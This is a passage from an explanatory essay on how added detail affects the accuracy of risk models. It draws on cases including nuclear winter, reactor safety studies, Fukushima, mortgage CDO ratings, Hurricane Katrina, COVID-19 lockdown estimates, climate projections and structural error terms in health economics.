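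In 2007, Robock, Toon and colleagues modeled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere of a climate model, and the simulated world cooled by more than 1°C. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modeled a similar war but also simulated a city fire and its smoke. Much less soot reached the stratosphere, and the effect on the climate was small. Robock, Toon and colleagues objected that the simulated area, which resembled an American suburb, had too little to burn for a firestorm to develop.

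Reisner's team modeled the fire in more detail, but this required a figure for how much burnable material a city contains, and the result depended on that figure. The earlier work assumed how much soot would rise and how high, instead of simulating the fire. With either approach, researchers still need to know what is in the buildings and how it burns.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided on the question. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, explains why it remains open. Researchers know much less about fuel in cities than in wild land. Past city fires may be poor guides, because building materials and safety standards have changed. Nobody knows how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings, and existing fire models cannot reliably predict how high the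 smoke would rise. The review committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate the outcome of any particular war.

The missing knowledge affects estimates of what disarmament would achieve. If a treaty halved the number of warheads that two countries would use against each other, a model in which cooling is proportional to the number of warheads would predict half the cooling. But the National Academies committee notes that the effect may level off once the smoke is thick enough, in which case halving a very large arsenal would reduce the cooling by much less than half. And if rain would remove most of the soot, there would be little cooling for the treaty to prevent. The treaty would still spare the people whom the extra warheads would have killed directly.

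The committee also states that uncertainty increases at every step from the explosions to the economic damage. The levelling off is an exception, because once smoke blocks nearly all the sunlight, doubling the amount makes little difference. In general, though, modelling more steps may not produce a more precise answer. The committee recommends better fire models and better maps of urban fuel. It also recommends running climate models with a range of plausible soot amounts and heights, which researchers can do before the fire models improve.

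### The case for leaving detail out

Ecologists have a name for the trade-off in the nuclear winter dispute. O'Neill's conjecture, after the ecologist Robert O'Neill, holds that adding parts to a model reduces the error from omissions but increases the error passed on from uncertain inputs. Statisticians know a similar idea as the bias-variance trade-off. If the model's estimates vary around their average because of uncertain inputs, then

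average squared error = (error from omissions)² + (spread from uncertain inputs)²

Suppose a simple model estimates how many percentage points a policy will take off a risk. The model omits a factor, which makes its estimates 3 points too high on average, and its uncertain inputs give the estimates a spread of 2 points. Its typical error is the square root of 3² + 2², or 3.6 points. Adding the missing factor removes the 3-point error but requires a new input. That input might add an independent spread of 4 points if the data on it are poor, or 2 points if they are good.

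| | Error from omission | Spread from inputs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Part added, poor data | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Part added, good data | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Adding the part removes an error of 3 points, so it makes the estimate more accurate only if the new input adds a spread of less than 3 points. If the data are poor and the spread is larger, the detailed model is less accurate than the simple one.

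Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, examined how detail affects the spread of a model's estimates. They measured a model's complexity in two ways. The first is the number of inputs that each account for more than 5% of the variation in the result, alone or in combination with others. The second is the number of inputs that must interact at once to explain 99% of that variation. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

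The researchers generated more than two million artificial models by combining 13 kinds of mathematical function at random. The results tended to become more uncertain as the models gained inputs and as more inputs interacted. Uncertainty also increased when the researchers kept the number of inputs at 15 and only added interactions. But the trend had exceptions, and extra inputs did not necessarily widen the range of results if the interactions stayed simple.

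Multiplication shows why interactions matter. If independent factors each have a standard deviation of 30% of their average, the product of two has a standard deviation of 43% of its average, and the product of five has a standard deviation of 73%. Adding has the opposite effect. If a total is split into four equal parts, each uncertain by 30% and with independent errors, the total is uncertain by only 15%. More detail can therefore narrow a range if it divides a total into separately measured parts, and widen it if it adds uncertain factors to a product.

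Puy and colleagues found this widening of uncertainty in a real chain, a model that follows radioactive waste as it leaks from a store into a surrounding buffer, then into the ground, and finally into drinking water. The number of influential inputs rose from one to two, then five, then six along the chain, and uncertainty grew most when the waste left the buffer. They conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity that leaves the buffer instead of the dose that people receive. Inspectors could enforce such a limit more easily, but to choose a safe one, regulators would still have to judge how much of the leak would reach people.

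Detailed models have drawbacks beyond the spread of their results. Puy and colleagues point out that a model that takes days to run once cannot run thousands of times, so its users may never learn how uncertain it is. They suspect that people sometimes think detailed models are more accurate because those models are so hard to test. Large models also tend to carry more authority, and they give modellers more places to adjust until the result suits a government's needs. An Imperial College model that informed Britain's response to COVID-19 had more than 900 parameters. Puy's article in The Conversation, *How a quest for mathematical truth and complex models*, puts the burden of proof on modellers who think that added detail makes estimates more accurate.

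Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, makes a related argument that he calls the innovation dilemma. A new model may be better than the standard one if it is right, but people have had less time to find its mistakes. Zyga (2017), in *Innovation dilemma suggests that 'better' models are not always better*, reports an example that compares how much error each model can tolerate while its argument still has a required probability of being sound. The standard model can tolerate more error than the new one unless the required probability is above 99.65%.

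Zyga reports that simpler models may be better for rare catastrophes because, as Ord and colleagues said, a flaw in the argument can be more likely than the event. The example only partly supports that advice. A 99.65% chance of being sound leaves a 0.35% chance of a flaw, which is 3,500 times a risk of one in a million. An analyst who wants the chance of a flaw to be smaller than the risk needs a far higher standard, and in the example the new model tolerates more error at high standards. Both models may tolerate little error there, since robustness falls as the requirement rises. A new model also isn't always the more detailed one. Reactor risk assessments are very detailed, but engineers have been finding mistakes in them for decades.

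### Added noise or hidden uncertainty

The finding that complex models give wider ranges could mean that the extra detail adds noise or that the simple model's range was too narrow. In the table above, both are true. An analyst can calculate the simple model's 2-point spread but can't see the 3-point error from what it omits, so the model looks accurate to within about 2 points when its typical error is 3.6. With poor data, the detailed model is less accurate, with a typical error of 4.5 points, but it isn't overconfident, because its stated spread is also 4.5.

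An analyst could keep the simple model's estimate and widen its range to allow for the missing part, without claiming to know how large that part is.

One of Puy and colleagues' own examples favours the second reading. To estimate how much water a wheat field needs, an analyst must choose among about 50 equations for evaporation, and the results of two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. When the researchers chose between those two at random in each run, the number of influential inputs rose only from five to six, but the result became much more uncertain. They conclude that using either equation alone overlooks an important source of uncertainty. The narrower range from using one equation came from the analyst's choice rather than from knowledge about the field.

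*Modelling complex systems of heterogeneous agents to better design sustainability transitions policy* (Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues, 2015) argues that simple models of climate policy can hide uncertainty in the same way. Many such models represent all consumers and firms as one perfectly rational decision-maker, who responds to a carbon tax by adopting clean technology as efficiently as possible. Mercure and colleagues argue that the tax's success in these models merely restates this assumption. Real people copy each other, have different incomes and may not know about the alternatives. A model that included these details would remove certainty that had no basis in evidence.

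The three epidemic models in Puy and colleagues' study are harder to classify. The simplest has no vaccination, the second adds it, and the third also separates people who have had one dose from those who have had two. The first two gave almost equally uncertain results, and the third's were more uncertain. The researchers suggest using the simplest model to forecast infections and the second to study the effects of vaccination, because the third model's extra detail does not make the options clearer. But the simplest model can't estimate what vaccination would do, however narrow its range, and the second can't compare giving everyone one dose with giving half as many people two doses. For that comparison, a wide range from the third model may be the best estimate available.

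Puy and colleagues also measured uncertainty in the number of people who are susceptible, infected or recovered, which is different from uncertainty about what a policy does. Suppose that the infection rate is unknown, so a model predicts anywhere from 100,000 to 1 million infections without a vaccine. If the vaccine prevents between 40% and 50% of infections in every run, the predicted size of the epidemic is very uncertain, but the vaccine's proportional effect is fairly certain. Extra detail might double the first range without changing the second. It could also widen the second without changing the first, for example by adding uncertainty about how quickly immunity fades after one dose. Puy and colleagues write that their most detailed model makes the relative effects of vaccination programmes less clear too, but their uncertainty figures are for the size of each group.

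Only a comparison with outcomes could show which reading is right in a given case. The simple model was hiding uncertainty if outcomes often fell outside its range, and the detail was adding noise if they usually fell inside it. Puy and colleagues deliberately studied models for questions where no outcome data exist, so their results show that detail tends to widen the range, but they can't show whether the narrower range was justified.

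## What past risk models predicted and what happened

Nuclear engineers, credit rating agencies, insurers, epidemiologists and climate scientists have published estimates that can be compared with later events. These comparisons are less exact than comparisons between two simulations, because the real system runs only once and people may change it after seeing the estimate. But they show what working analysts left out and which decisions relied on their estimates.

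### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of reactor accidents. It needed to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, the law that limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. Some officials also wanted to prove that reactors were safe, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* by Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian. Sixty people spent three years on the project, using event trees and fault trees.

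The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, give or take a factor of five. It estimated that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people once in a million years, about as often as a meteor would kill that many Americans. The study team conceded that nobody could prove the analysis was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

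In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, outside reviewers Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the study's error bounds "greatly understated". They thought the study dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, and they doubted its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. But the study also gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and it used many of the pessimistic assumptions that regulators prefer. The reviewers had no way of judging which of these errors were larger, so they could not determine whether the risk estimate was too high or too low.

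The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, was more confident that the estimate was too high. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the 1975 figure was probably too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. According to the same paper, though, the study's error bars were 13 times too small, so the industry's own researchers agreed that the study was overconfident.

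The NRC had publicised the study's overall estimate, but in January 1979 it announced that it no longer regarded the estimate as reliable. It still allowed its staff to use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements, if they took the criticisms into account. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident. Its ranking of causes was useful even though its overall estimate was unreliable. Lewis and colleagues had complained only months before the accident that the NRC paid too little attention to these findings in its research and regulation.

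*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years at US plants of this type (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If the total yearly chance per reactor is one in 20,000, as originally estimated, the probability of at least one accident in that time is about 17%, so one accident does not refute the estimate. If the chance is 12 times smaller, as EPRI thought likely, the probability is under 2%. The US record therefore fits the original estimate better than the industry's correction.

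### Fukushima and the worldwide record

Before 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company estimated the chance of core damage at its two Fukushima plants at about one in a million per reactor-year. Japan's regulator had asked plant owners for risk assessments to support issuing and renewing licences. According to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the models covered only events that start inside a plant, which excluded earthquakes and tsunamis. They also considered one reactor at a time and assumed that a neighbouring reactor could supply power if the grid failed.

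In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Unit 5 got power from a generator at Unit 6, but Units 1, 2 and 3 had no such supply, and their cores melted. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, notes that the tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators. If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, 12 of the 13 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

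Leaving out tsunamis also hid the value of some precautions. In a model without tsunamis, building a higher sea wall or putting a generator on a hill has no benefit, while adding another generator beside the existing ones appears to make the plant safer.

Raju compared manufacturers' estimates with the worldwide record up to the end of 2012. He counted eight commercial reactors that had suffered core damage in 15,247 reactor-years. The table shows how many such accidents several published estimates imply for the same period.

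| Estimate | Chance of core damage per reactor-year | Accidents in 15,247 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.8 expected |
| Fukushima plants, before 2011 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 expected |
| AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.008 expected |
| Worldwide record | 1 in 1,900 | 8 observed |

The three meltdowns at Fukushima had the same cause. Counting them as one leaves six accidents, which is still far more than any of the estimates implies.

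But these estimates were for specific designs, not the world's average reactor. The Reactor Safety Study covered American designs of the 1970s, whereas Raju's list includes Chernobyl and two gas-cooled French reactors. Nobody had yet operated an AP1000. Raju found that the gap remained even if he assumed that safety had improved exponentially over time. Westinghouse's estimate does include earthquakes and floods, which were the most obvious omission at Fukushima. Still, it implies that the AP1000 is about a thousand times safer than the average reactor so far, which is a large claim to accept from a calculation alone.

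Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, object to using worldwide averages at all. Such averages treat all reactors as interchangeable, although plants differ in design, location and regulation, and many have changed since the accidents. Recent models of individual US plants give yearly risks from about one in 250,000 to one in 10,000. A worldwide accident rate is itself a coarse model, and a plant's owner cannot use it to estimate the effect of a new pump. But Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the accident record and the models gives analysts good reason to re-examine their standard methods.

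The US record alone is consistent with the models' estimates. From one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, Siu and colleagues calculate that the yearly risk per reactor could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 100,000 to one in 1,250. The average of the recent US models, about one in 20,000, is within that range.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that earlier studies had "almost universally" found that the nuclear industry's models greatly underestimated the risk. But *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) used near-accidents, which provide more data than meltdowns, to estimate recent risk, mainly at Western reactors, and found it similar to what the models predicted. The models may describe these plants reasonably well, while the worldwide record also includes older or less safe ones.

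Siu and colleagues add that the estimated change in risk from a plant modification is less sensitive to many uncertainties than the estimated total risk, because the same errors appear in the estimates from before and after the modification. This works when the modification does not affect whatever the model leaves out. Leaving tsunamis out of the model hardly matters when an owner is comparing two brands of valve, but it matters a great deal when the owner is choosing where to put the generators.

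### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold many collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the payments into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the top one loses money only when losses are large. Rating agencies used models to estimate each tranche's chance of default. By 2007, about 60% of such structured products worldwide were rated AAA, the top rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues. Investors whose rules required highly rated assets could buy the AAA-rated products.

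The risk to the top tranche of a mortgage pool depends heavily on how likely the mortgages are to default together. In an invented example, a pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that house prices fall across the country, in which case each mortgage has a 30% chance of default. Otherwise each mortgage has about a 3.7% chance of default, which keeps its overall chance at 5%. The top tranche now has about a one in 20 chance of losing money.

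| Chance that the top tranche loses money | Defaults independent | House prices can fall everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of 100 mortgages | 1 in 50 million | 4.9% |
| Pool of 1,000 mortgages | Practically zero | 5.0% |

Like extra pumps that share a cause of failure, a larger pool of mortgages gives no protection against a crash that affects them all.

The agencies' models assumed links between defaults that were too weak. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) offers anecdotal evidence that a main cause of the failure was reliance on models that ignored how a weak economy makes defaults happen together. The agencies pointed out in their defence that the fall in house prices was unprecedented and unexpected, but they did not need to predict it. In the example above, allowing a 5% chance of such a fall is enough to show that the top tranche is unsafe.

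The economic consultancy Fideres reports that AAA-rated CDOs built from asset-backed securities in 2006 defaulted at 5,000 times the rate Standard & Poor's had predicted. This is probably close to the worst case, because this type of security was hit badly, these CDOs date from just before the crisis, and Fideres is a critic of the agencies. The ratio is also so large partly because the predicted rate was so small. If an agency predicts that one security in 10,000 will default and half of them do, the actual rate is 5,000 times the predicted one.

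Adjustments made outside the models were also a problem. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 and found that a rating agency's own model was more accurate than the ratings the agency gave. The AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied, and CDOs with larger adjustments later performed worse. If the agency had followed its model and its published default standards, those tranches would have been rated BBB on average, well below AAA.

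Some issuers may also have shopped around for the most generous agency. *Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later. But over 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping can explain only part of the failure. Griffin and Tang's result does not show that the models were sound, because a model can be better than the ratings and still greatly underestimate the chance of a crash. A more realistic model would have helped only if the agencies had followed it.

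### Hurricane Katrina

Insurers use catastrophe models to set prices and to decide how much insurance to buy for themselves. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005, modelling firms quickly estimated the cost. Holborn (2005), a presentation by a reinsurance broker, lists three firms' estimates from four days after the storm:

| Modelling firm | Estimated wind losses |
|---|---|
| EQE | $9–17 billion |
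| AIR | $12–26 billion |
| RMS | $20–35 billion |

Holborn warned that these estimates were all too low because they left out insured flood losses, most marine losses and other costs. About a week later, RMS raised its estimate to as much as $60 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *How Did Catastrophe Models Weather Katrina?* (2005). Analysts observed that most models would have treated Katrina as a $10 billion event at most, when it cost insurers more than $40 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Lloyd’s Comments on Cat Models* (2006).

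Bloomberg Law's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025) reports that catastrophe models overestimated the strength of the New Orleans levees, underestimated how much commercial property was at risk, and did not fully account for storm surge, the seawater that the wind pushed into the city.

Modellers and insurers disagreed about who was to blame for underestimating the losses from Hurricane Katrina. In Canadian Underwriter's *Katrina indicates shortfalls of cat models*, an executive at the modelling firm RMS says that insurers had supplied "outdated, incomplete, poorly resolved and miscoded" data about the property they covered. An executive at the insurer Chubb says that losses far exceeded what the models had suggested. Both complaints could be true, though each side had an interest in blaming the other.

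The catastrophe modeller Karen Clark reviewed Hurricane Katrina ten years later in Carrier Management (2015). Some insurers had failed to enter floating casinos into their models, but Clark argues that such omissions do not explain all of the error. She also thinks the models should have accounted for a loss of Katrina's size. If so, a model could have given a reasonable total loss for a bad hurricane without predicting which levee would fail.

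Leaving floods out of the model would also distort comparisons of safety measures. It would exaggerate the share of losses that stronger roofs prevent, just as leaving out misuse exaggerated the benefit of the AI shutdown rule. A model that assumed the levees always hold would show no benefit from strengthening them.

Using one model for several decisions repeats its omissions in each one. Holborn warned insurers about using the same model to price policies and to set aside money for claims. If that model leaves out floods, the insurer charges too little for its policies and then sets aside too little money after a storm.

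### Which measures slowed COVID-19

In 2020 researchers at Imperial College London estimated how much each of five government measures had slowed the spread of COVID-19 in 11 European countries. The measures were school closures, bans on public events, lockdowns, advice to keep a distance from others, and instructions for sick people to isolate. Using deaths up to early May, the researchers attributed most of the reduction in transmission to lockdowns. Governments needed estimates like this to decide which restrictions they could safely lift.

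Critics ran the original code and argued that the data did not justify conclusions about individual measures. Many governments had introduced several measures within days of each other, and deaths follow infections by a varying number of weeks, so it is hard to tell from the data which measure came just before the decline.

To see the problem, suppose each infected person passes the virus to an average of three others. Schools close, a lockdown follows a few days later, and the average falls to 0.75, so the epidemic shrinks. Several explanations fit this fall equally well, but they imply different results if the government lifts one of the measures:

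| Explanation of the fall from 3 to 0.75 | If schools reopen | If the lockdown ends |
|---|---|---|
| Each measure halved transmission | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The lockdown did everything | 0.75 | 3 |
| The lockdown halved transmission, and people's own caution halved it again | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The epidemic grows when the average is above one, so reopening schools restarts it under one of the explanations and is harmless under the other two. The total effect is the same in every row, so an analyst could estimate it accurately and still give the government bad advice about schools.

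The Imperial model assumed that transmission changed only when a government introduced a measure, so it attributed the effect of any voluntary change in behaviour to one of those measures. Sweden's epidemic also slowed, even though it had no lockdown, which suggests that this assumption matters. But Sweden did adopt milder measures, so we cannot tell from its experience how much of the slowdown came from people's own caution and how much from government advice.

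The Imperial team, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), answered the critics in *Reply to: The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. Another research group tested how sensitive several models of this kind were to their assumptions. It found the Imperial model highly sensitive, but acknowledged that the Imperial team did not claim to distinguish the effects of individual measures.

The criticism does not show that lockdowns failed, because a model may be unable to separate the effects of measures introduced close together, even when one of them had most of the effect. The analysis estimated separate effects for five measures, which was more detail than the data on deaths could support. A coarser estimate of their combined effect would have been more reliable, but of little use to a government deciding whether to open schools.

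### Early climate models

Some simple models have predicted well for decades. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared models published between 1970 and 2007 with later measurements of average surface temperature. They judged the models skilful, and most of the projections agreed with the observed warming. The United Nations climate panel (IPCC) has a figure, *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, that includes projections from as early as 1970.

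A projection can be wrong because the climate model is wrong or because people emit more or less greenhouse gas than the projection's author expected. Hausfather and colleagues therefore compared projected and actual warming both over time and per unit of forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other outside factors.

Suppose a scientist projected 1.5 units of forcing and 0.9°C of warming, but the actual figures were 1 unit and 0.6°C. The warming projection was 50% too high, but the model's estimate of 0.6°C per unit was right. Allowing for such errors in forcing improved the match between the real projections and the observations.

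The second comparison is more relevant to policy, because estimating how much a cut in emissions would limit warming requires knowing how temperature responds to a change in forcing. Hausfather and colleagues relied on this relationship being nearly linear. In the terms of the consistency condition, total forcing is a fairly good summary because different ways of producing the same total lead to roughly the same average warming. The reservoir example worked for the same reason. The climate is also not affected by published forecasts, unlike the consumers in Lucas's example.

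But a climate policy has to change people's behaviour before it changes forcing. If a carbon tax is meant to reduce forcing by 1 unit, a perfect climate model with a response of 0.6°C per unit predicts 0.6°C less warming. If firms find ways around the tax and forcing falls by only half a unit, the tax prevents only 0.3°C of warming. The second comparison corrects for errors in forcing, so it cannot test whether anyone can predict how a tax affects emissions.

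The models' success in predicting warming also concerns only the global average. A model could get that average right without correctly predicting rainfall in one country or the height of a storm surge, and a town deciding whether to build a sea wall needs to know the local surge height.

The scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) concluded that the result should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". Agreement between predicted and observed warming per unit of forcing is good evidence for this, since a model that got the temperature right by luck could still fail that test. The agreement also supports using the models to estimate how much a given cut in forcing would limit warming, but not whether a particular treaty would achieve that cut.

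### Why the record is hard to read

Failures attract more attention than successes. Suppose 500 models each correctly estimate the yearly risk of a different disaster at one in 1,000. About five of those disasters will happen within ten years. Someone who investigates only those five will find that each model had given its disaster a very low probability, although none of the models was wrong. The investigator may also find missing details in all five models, since every model leaves something out, and overlook the same omissions in the other 495.

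This applies less to the mortgage ratings, because thousands of tranches had predicted default rates and many failed in the same few years. But those failures had a common cause, so they count as far fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

Very small risks are almost impossible to check directly. After *T* reactor-years without an accident, an analyst can rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 3/*T*. Confirming that the risk is below one in a million would take three million reactor-years without an accident, or 7,500 years for 400 reactors. A model that gives an estimate of one in a million can be refuted much sooner, since even one accident in the first 1,000 reactor-years would be strong evidence against that estimate.

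A policy's effect is harder to check than a risk, because nobody observes the same system both with and without the policy. Models from the 1990s estimated a chance of about 1% a year of a core-damage accident somewhere in a fleet of 100 US reactors. Recent models estimate about 0.5% a year for the whole US fleet. Siu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to safer plants and partly to better modelling.

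Thirty years without an accident would be weak evidence that the risk had halved. The chance of such a record is about 74% if the yearly risk is 1% and 86% if it is 0.5%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would then give the lower one a probability of only 54%.

A warning that prevents a disaster can also look like a mistake. If a model predicts that a levee will fail and the city strengthens it, the next storm may pass without a flood. Critics can then say the model overestimated the danger, and the city cannot test whether the old levee would have failed.

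Analysts have more data on the parts of a system than on the whole. The NRC compared the modelled reliability of five types of reactor safety system with operating records. Siu and colleagues report that the two were reasonably consistent for four types, and that there were too few data to judge the fifth. They also note that early analysts, who relied on expert judgement, overestimated how often accident-starting events occur. These checks give some support to the numbers analysts put into reactor models. But the pre-2011 Fukushima models could have passed all of them, because records of ordinary failures don't include tsunamis.

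## Estimating the error caused by a model's structure

For most catastrophes, there are too few outcomes to test a model against. Analysts can instead estimate the error caused by its structure by breaking the model into steps and judging how wrong each one could be. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott developed this method in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models* (2012) for public health spending, where outcomes are also hard to observe because the benefits may take decades to appear.

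### An error term for each step

Strong and colleagues start from the equation

*Z* = *f*(*X*) + *δ*

where *Z* is the true value of whatever the model predicts, *f* is the model, *X* stands for the true values of its inputs, and *δ* is the structural error, or discrepancy. When there are past observations, statisticians can estimate *δ* from the gap between predictions and results. Otherwise someone has to judge it. Few people could say how wrong a whole model is, except perhaps to the nearest order of magnitude, but they may do better with its parts. The analyst therefore takes these steps:

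1. Split the model into sub-functions, each of which calculates one quantity from a few others. Ideally, someone could observe these quantities in the real world.
2. Ask of each sub-function whether correct inputs would give a correct output.
3. If not, add an error term to that sub-function, with a probability distribution for its size.
4. Run the model many times, drawing the inputs and the error terms at random.
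5. Find out which error terms account for most of the uncertainty in the result.
6. Rebuild those parts of the model, and repeat.

The coarse model of two reactor pumps squares a single pump's failure rate to estimate the chance that both fail. This sub-function needs an error term because the pumps may not fail independently. The sub-function that subtracts the risk after an intervention from the risk before it doesn't need one, because it is correct by definition.

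An analyst can also choose where in the model to put the error terms. The analyst needs fewer of them close to the model's final output, but their size is harder to judge there (Strong, 2012, *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models*, doctoral thesis).

### Exercise on prescription

Strong and colleagues tried the method on a programme in which doctors prescribe exercise. They simplified a model that supported guidance from NICE, which advises the UK's National Health Service. The model estimates how many people take up exercise with and without the programme, how many keep it up, and how many get heart disease, a stroke or diabetes. It values an extra year of life in full health at £20,000 and subtracts the costs to give a net benefit per person.

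The researchers then looked for possible structural errors. The model includes only those three diseases, and it assumes that they occur independently and that the cost of treating someone with two of them is the sum of the costs of treating each alone. In all, the researchers added 48 error terms, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 5% of the quantity it corrected.

| | Average net benefit | 95% interval | Chance that the programme is cost-effective |
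|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 77% |
| Error terms added | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 66% |
| After remodelling | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 59% |

The average stayed at £247 because every error term averaged zero, but the interval became more than 75% wider. Errors of 5% widened it this much because the programme has such a small effect. In the model's inputs, the programme raises the share of people who keep exercising from about 12% to 15%. That raises the share who stay free of all three diseases by only about 0.2 percentage points, and a small error in either group's figure can be that large.

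To find the errors that mattered most, the researchers calculated, for each error term, how much the variance in net benefit would fall on average if that term's true value were known. Eight of the 48 terms each accounted for about 5% or more of the variance, and the rest for at most 2.5% each. All eight concerned the share of people who end up with each combination of diseases. The researchers had chosen the assumed error size of 5% informally, so they also tried 81 combinations of error sizes from 2.5% to 10%, and the same part of the model mattered most in all of them.

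A different assumption may have made the interval too wide. The researchers treated the errors in the two groups as independent, but many structural errors would affect both groups in the same way and largely cancel when the analyst compares them. If each group's figure has an error with standard deviation *s*, and the two errors have correlation *ρ*, the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of

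*s* × √(2(1 − *ρ*))

This is 1.41*s* if the errors are independent but only 0.45*s* if their correlation is 0.9.

Next, the researchers rebuilt the part of the model that the error terms had identified as important. The base model assumed that about half of new exercisers would keep exercising permanently. In the new version, about half of those still exercising stop each year, and exercise takes four years to become fully protective. A typical new exerciser then gets less than a quarter of the full health benefit, instead of half, and the average net benefit falls to £71. The error terms could not have shown that the original estimate was too high, because they averaged zero.

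The new interval is narrower than the base model's, but it appears to cover only uncertainty about the inputs, so someone would have to repeat the analysis to estimate the remaining structural error. The result also depends on a new input, the share of exercisers who carry on each year. If that share were 70% instead of 50%, the average net benefit would be roughly £200. Strong and colleagues describe this as transferring uncertainty from the structure to the inputs. They recommend adding detail where the error terms have a large influence and data on the new inputs are available. A follow-up survey of patients could provide those data here.

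### What a better model is worth

A large structural error does no harm to a decision that would be the same without it. Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough?*, therefore calculate what it would be worth to learn the error terms before making the decision:

value of learning *δ* = E[max E(benefit | *δ*)] − max E(benefit)

E means the expected value, and "max" means choosing the policy with the highest expected benefit. The first term is the expected benefit of choosing after learning the errors, and the second is the expected benefit of choosing now. Strong and Oakley treat the difference as a loose upper limit on the expected value of model improvement, because a better model would usually add new uncertain inputs.

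Suppose the owner of the two reactor pumps can afford either a third pump or separate rooms, at the same price. The owner thinks there is a 30% chance that the pumps have a shared cause of failure, as in the detailed model.

| Cut in risk, per 10,000 | No shared cause (70% likely) | Shared cause (30% likely) | Expected cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a third pump | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Separate the pumps | 0 | 2.45 | 0.74 |
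| Find out first, then choose | 0.99 | 2.45 | 1.43 |

If the owner has to decide now, the third pump is the better choice. But finding out first would raise the expected cut by 0.47 in 10,000, or almost half. If the plant will need its backup cooling four times in its remaining life, and losing it would cost $10 billion, the answer is worth about $1.9 million to the owner.

A real investigation might give the wrong answer. If it is right 80% of the time, the expected cut is 1.20 in 10,000, about half the gain from a perfect investigation. If it is right only 60% of the time, it is worth almost nothing, because even a report of a shared cause would leave the two options nearly tied.

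Adding a missing detail to a model has no value for a given choice if it would not change that choice. Suppose the owner is instead unsure whether to believe the coarse model or the version based on US records, in which a shared cause often leaves one of three pumps working. The baseline risk is about three times as high in that version, but the third pump is the better choice in both. It wins by 0.99 to 0 in the coarse model and by about 2.4 to 1 in the other, so learning which model is right would not change the purchase. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, argued more generally that whether a model is good enough depends on the decision and on the people who must use the results. Poh and Horvitz (1993), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, defined the expected value of adding a factor to a model, such as adding wind speed to a party host's weather forecast.

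Strong's thesis applies the calculation to an old model of HIV treatment that compares one drug with a combination of two. The model is medically out of date, but it shows how much the answer depends on the suspected flaw. Strong considered three:

| Suspected flaw in the model | Value of learning the error terms, per patient | Share of the value of resolving all uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of death changes over time | £8 | 2% |
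| The combination becomes less effective over time | £110 | 33% |
| Patients' earlier health affects their later risk | £699 | 73% |

Strong concluded that the simple model was good enough if the first flaw was the only one, and that a better model might be worthwhile for the other two. But the £699 may be too high. Strong assumed that the first flaw's errors had a correlation of 0.9 between the two treatments, so they mostly cancelled, while the third flaw's errors were larger and independent between treatments. The values also depend on a willingness to pay £12,000 for a year of life, which Strong chose so that the decision would be close. At £30,000, the combination was almost certainly worth buying, so learning the error terms was worth practically nothing.

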